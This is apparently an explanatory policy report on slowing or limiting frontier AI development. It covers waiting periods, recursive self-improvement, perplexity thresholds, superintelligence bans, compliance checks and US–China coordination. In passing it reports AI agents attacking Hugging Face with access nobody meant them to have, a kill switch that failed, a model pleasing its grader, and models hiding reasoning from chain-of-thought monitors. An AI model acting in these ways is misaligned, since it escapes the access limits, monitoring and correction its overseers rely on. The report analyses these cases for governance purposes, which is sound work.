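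| SB 53's internal-use reports | California would receive a summary of the developer's risk assessment, normally every three months | Officials couldn't stop the use, and the law sets no minimum quality for the assessment |
| State incident reports | Possibly reveal that the model had deceived its developer | Most failures that injured nobody |
| China's interim measures | Nothing | They cover services to the public |
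| June executive order | Nothing | It concerns models that a developer is about to release |
| Export controls | Could keep foreign employees away from the model | American employees could go on using it |
| FTC | Could punish false public claims about internal safeguards | The danger itself, if the company made no such claims |
| Liability | Gives the developer a reason for care | Victims can normally claim only after the harm |
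| Amodei's outline | Would require an assessment first, put evaluators inside and let the government stop the use | Nothing until Congress passes it |

Most of these tools work only if officials know the model exists. If the developer's summary is vague, officials may learn of the danger only from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general or a federal authority, but mainly those whose job is to manage such risks. An engineer on another team who noticed the grid attacks would have less protection. If she told the state anyway, it could investigate and fine the developer, but it would have to ask the federal government to stop the model.

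## Limiting how fast and how far AI is developed

A developer can use a powerful model to build the next one even without releasing it. If the next model is better at AI research, it can speed up work on its successor, in a cycle called recursive self-improvement. This cycle may not leave enough time for tests, audits and human supervision. Some researchers, campaigners and company leaders therefore want to limit how fast AI develops or how capable it may become.

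### When AI builds better AI

Suppose a developer takes 12 months to produce a model, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. Successive models then take 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 and 2.4 months. If outside evaluators need three months to examine a model properly, the fifth model is ready before they finish examining the fourth. The developer's own staff face the same deadline, and they may understand less of each model if AI agents designed most of its training.

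These figures are invented, and the cycle might not speed up at all, because improvements tend to get harder to find. If each new model takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but research also gets 1.5 times as fast, every model still takes 12 months.

The best public evidence on the pace of AI development comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. Progress on messier work may be slower, but METR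 found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One company's recent trend is a weak basis for predicting a date, but it is a good reason to prepare.

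Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the cycle too. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he doesn't think greatly accelerating this research is the right collective choice. In his view, no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

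### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei saw little point in a pause when campaigners called for one in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from bacteria. In September 2026 he said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research on current models could greatly reduce the danger.

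Amodei still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". In his view, it would delay the benefits of AI and could let authoritarian states develop advanced AI first. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this.

As a compromise, he proposes a legal waiting period. For 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This would give evaluators time to examine the model before it influenced its successors. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 77 days, so even 90 days would leave little time to fix any problems.

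A fixed wait has more effect as the cycle speeds up. This is the invented example again, with three months added to each model:

| Model | Months without a wait | Months with a wait | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 15 | 25% |
| Second | 8 | 11 | 38% |
| Third | 5.3 | 8.3 | 56% |
| Fourth | 3.6 | 6.6 | 84% |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 5.4 | 127% |

The table assumes that all research stops during the wait. In practice people would carry on with older models, so the delay would be shorter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the delay using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, his research group. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. They also generously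 assume that the wait would cover every small improvement. If it covered only "significantly" better models, a developer could avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic is trying a 14-day period in which it may use a new frontier model for safety and security, but not to make later models more capable. It has also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

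The 14-day wait may delay AI development more than the six-week postponement. Lifland estimates that the wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay his two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. He expects the postponement to delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because researchers can keep finding better methods before the training run begins.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

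OpenAI wants to limit both how capable AI becomes and how fast it develops. On 30 November Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may surpass human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for a limit because, even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

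The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before each step up, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They also want the rules to apply to everyone so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and point out that OpenAI's pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage.

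The first threshold would depend on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) proposed three kinds of test. One changes something in a task and checks whether the model's written reasoning reveals the effect. The other two check whether a monitor can use the reasoning to work out how the model reached its answer, or whether the result has some property, such as a hidden shortcut. Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading the reasoning of its Astra models, so the company needs such tests soon.

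Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. A developer could endorse it in its current form without changing its own plans.

### What perplexity measures

To track progress towards these limits, OpenAI suggests perplexity. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are on text it hasn't seen. Suppose a passage has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1:

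0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.01

Perplexity = (1 ÷ 0.01)^(1/4) ≈ 3.2

The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. If a better model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the product would be 0.04 and the perplexity about 2.2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss or log-perplexity, which is 1.15 for the first model and 0.80 for the second.

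*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's own log-perplexity figures, which are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A more recent model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gives the correct token rises from about 37% to 47%.

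Developers can measure a model's perplexity soon after pretraining, before they teach it to use tools or write code. Perplexity also reflects improvements in efficiency that a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, preferred perplexity to compute for this reason.

### What perplexity misses

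Much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which perplexity doesn't measure. Anthropic's chief science officer replied to OpenAI with examples. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared several models' losses with their scores on a capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
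| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. The o3 experiment partly supports this concern, since later stages of reinforcement learning made the model more inclined to please its grader.

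Companies can also change their scores without changing the model's ability much, for example by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test. Each company splits text into tokens differently and measures loss with its own code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare the companies' trends but not their scores. He would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

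*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves mathematically that low perplexity doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Suppose two models each choose between two tokens, twice. The first gives the right token a probability of 0.51 both times, so it is right both times and has a perplexity of 1.96. The second gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and then 0.45, so it is right only once, but its perplexity is 1.50, which looks better.

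Perplexity may be more useful as a warning that monitoring has become less reliable than as a measure of how dangerous a finished model is. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then miss more of what such models do. A developer could therefore repeat its monitoring tests when perplexity falls.

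### Pausing to negotiate

The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland argues that this would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He thinks the US should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead, while also trying to slow China down.

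Until such a deal exists, he favours a cap on the computing power developers use for AI research. He has less confidence in Amodei's proposal to block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities, because officials would have to judge each case and the science of risk assessment is still immature. A compute cap requires far less judgement, but it slows safe research as well as dangerous research.

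California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier research, and would impose a waiting period before they could use a new model to automate that research. The limits would start on 1 April 2027 for developers that spent over $1 billion on such research in the previous year. Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

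### Prohibiting superintelligence

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, wants governments to forbid superintelligence. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent anyone from building it for 20 years. Countries would also ban the steps most likely to lead to superintelligence, such as AI that improves other AI at machine speed, and would require licenses to develop powerful general models. A treaty would then extend the rules worldwide.

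Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, makes a related case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would prohibit systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but would keep building more limited tools. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous, and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins may far outperform scientists at that task, but neither can do most other work. His suggested limits include a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training, a level that leading models have now reached.

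Neither plan rejects AI in general. The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which a government has to show that a product is dangerous before banning it.

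In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) called it a plan for comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. The objection has some merit, because nobody can recognise superintelligence before it exists, so officials would have to restrict the chips, training runs and research that might produce it. Those powers could outlast the danger or serve a government that wanted a monopoly on AI. Supporters would reply that a company that built a superintelligence it could control would hold even more power.

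### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind these proposals. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it. A new model may appear in months, but a hospital still has to test it, train its staff and settle who is liable. Those delays give people time to find and correct problems.

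They also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a system can harm the world only through the access people give it, and that engineers already know many ways to restrict access and stop a faulty machine. They expect much of people's future work to consist of controlling AI. They consider superintelligence too vague an idea to guide policy, and the catastrophes others predict from misaligned AI highly speculative.

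Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, a government could pay for repairs to old software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and protect whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licensed developers because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those developers. Resilience would also protect against models that somebody develops in secret or publishes openly, which a pause can't reliably do.

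The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both sides. OpenAI's agents used access that nobody meant them to have, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people decide how much power a system gets. But Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by itself, as a resilient organisation should. The argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI research, because a developer is the first user of its own model and can start using it within days. If AI doubles the pace of that research, hospitals and schools may still adopt AI slowly while it changes much faster than they expected.

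### Losing the lead

Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause because careful developers who paused would hand the lead to careless ones. The same reasoning applies to countries. If the United States paused and a Chinese company reached superintelligence first, the pause would have changed who built it without making it safer. Pachocki makes the related argument that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. He considers this the strongest reason to train smarter models quickly.

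When Amodei first proposed slowing down, the heads of several rivals agreed within hours. According to Parekh, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax. Parekh also reports that Huang and Amodei have disagreed all year about China and open models. Both have money at stake, since a slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips and could protect the place of Amodei's company, Anthropic, among the leaders.

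Amodei says US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei still thinks this lead is large enough for the US to take reasonable precautions, and that tighter controls on chip exports can preserve it. Mowshowitz accepts this argument but criticises Amodei's wider strategy of staying in front so that others copy Anthropic's safety practices. He argues that by racing to lead, Anthropic also encourages others to race.

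### Whether people could control a superhuman system

Aguirre thinks people couldn't control such a system, even if it had no hostile aims. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he compares its overseers to a chief executive whose company runs much faster than she does. If AI agents work 50 times as fast as people, a supervisor who sleeps for eight hours misses 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. She must either let the agents decide for themselves or give up most of the benefit of having them. If Cohen and colleagues are right that some agents can't be tested safely, she also couldn't rely on testing those agents beforehand.

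Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can control a system without matching its speed or intelligence. Shareholders control companies full of experts whose work they don't understand. But the law also restrains those experts, and they can't quickly make many copies of themselves, as an AI system might.

The incidents of 2026 don't settle whether people can control advanced AI. A pessimist could take OpenAI's failed kill switch to mean that people can't control even today's models, while an optimist could see an ordinary engineering failure that can be fixed. None of the systems involved was superhuman in general. OpenAI's concession that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond control is better evidence, because the company has strong commercial reasons to claim the opposite.

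### How much time safety work needs

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI speeding up safety research, and ControlAI plans for 20 years. Nobody can derive these figures from past progress, because researchers have no agreed measure of how much of the problem remains.

If the US leads China by 6 to 12 months, it can delay AI development on its own by at most a year before losing its lead. A year is the bottom of Amodei's range and far below everyone else's. Even his plan therefore depends on export controls holding China back or on China slowing down too.

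### Whether anyone could check compliance

The largest training runs would be hard to hide. Assume again that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training a model with 10²⁷ operations in 90 days would take:

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 320,000 chips

They would each use about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, or roughly 450 megawatts in total, about as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a site that size.

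Stricter limits are harder to check. In 2025, researchers at MIRI, a group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, drafted an international agreement that would forbid training AI with more than 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size needs only about 320 chips over the same period, which could fit in one large room. The agreement would therefore require governments to track advanced chips and keep even small clusters in monitored places. As methods improve, developers may be able to train equally capable AI with fewer operations, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

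To verify a waiting period, an inspector would have to know which model wrote which piece of code and for what purpose, which chip counts don't show. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee a company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. Embedded evaluators could check those figures at American companies. Chinese inspectors at Anthropic, or American inspectors at a Chinese developer, are much harder to imagine because each side would fear losing its secrets.

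### Whether China would reciprocate

China's leaders now speak about losing control of AI in terms close to those of Western campaigners, as Xi did in his speech on human control. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

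Britain has called for an international pact on human control. The United States took a smaller practical step around a Chinese state visit in September, when the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the move. If a model escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, a call could stop officials from mistaking the attack for an act of war. But the hotline would not limit anyone's training runs, and each government would still decide what to report.

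China's statements suggest that a negotiation is worth trying, but they are weaker evidence that it would succeed. If each government prefers a joint slowdown to a race, the main obstacle is checking compliance. But if either would rather race while the other waits, a deal would also need penalties, because inspections can only reveal cheating. Amodei wants to tighten export controls while seeking coordination, which complicates the offer because Beijing could see a slowdown on those terms as a way to make its disadvantage permanent. Lifland would try to slow China by other means only after talks had failed.

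It is also doubtful that the United States would reciprocate. China would be asked to trust a country whose government rejected a slowdown in September and has never accepted a binding limit on its own developers.
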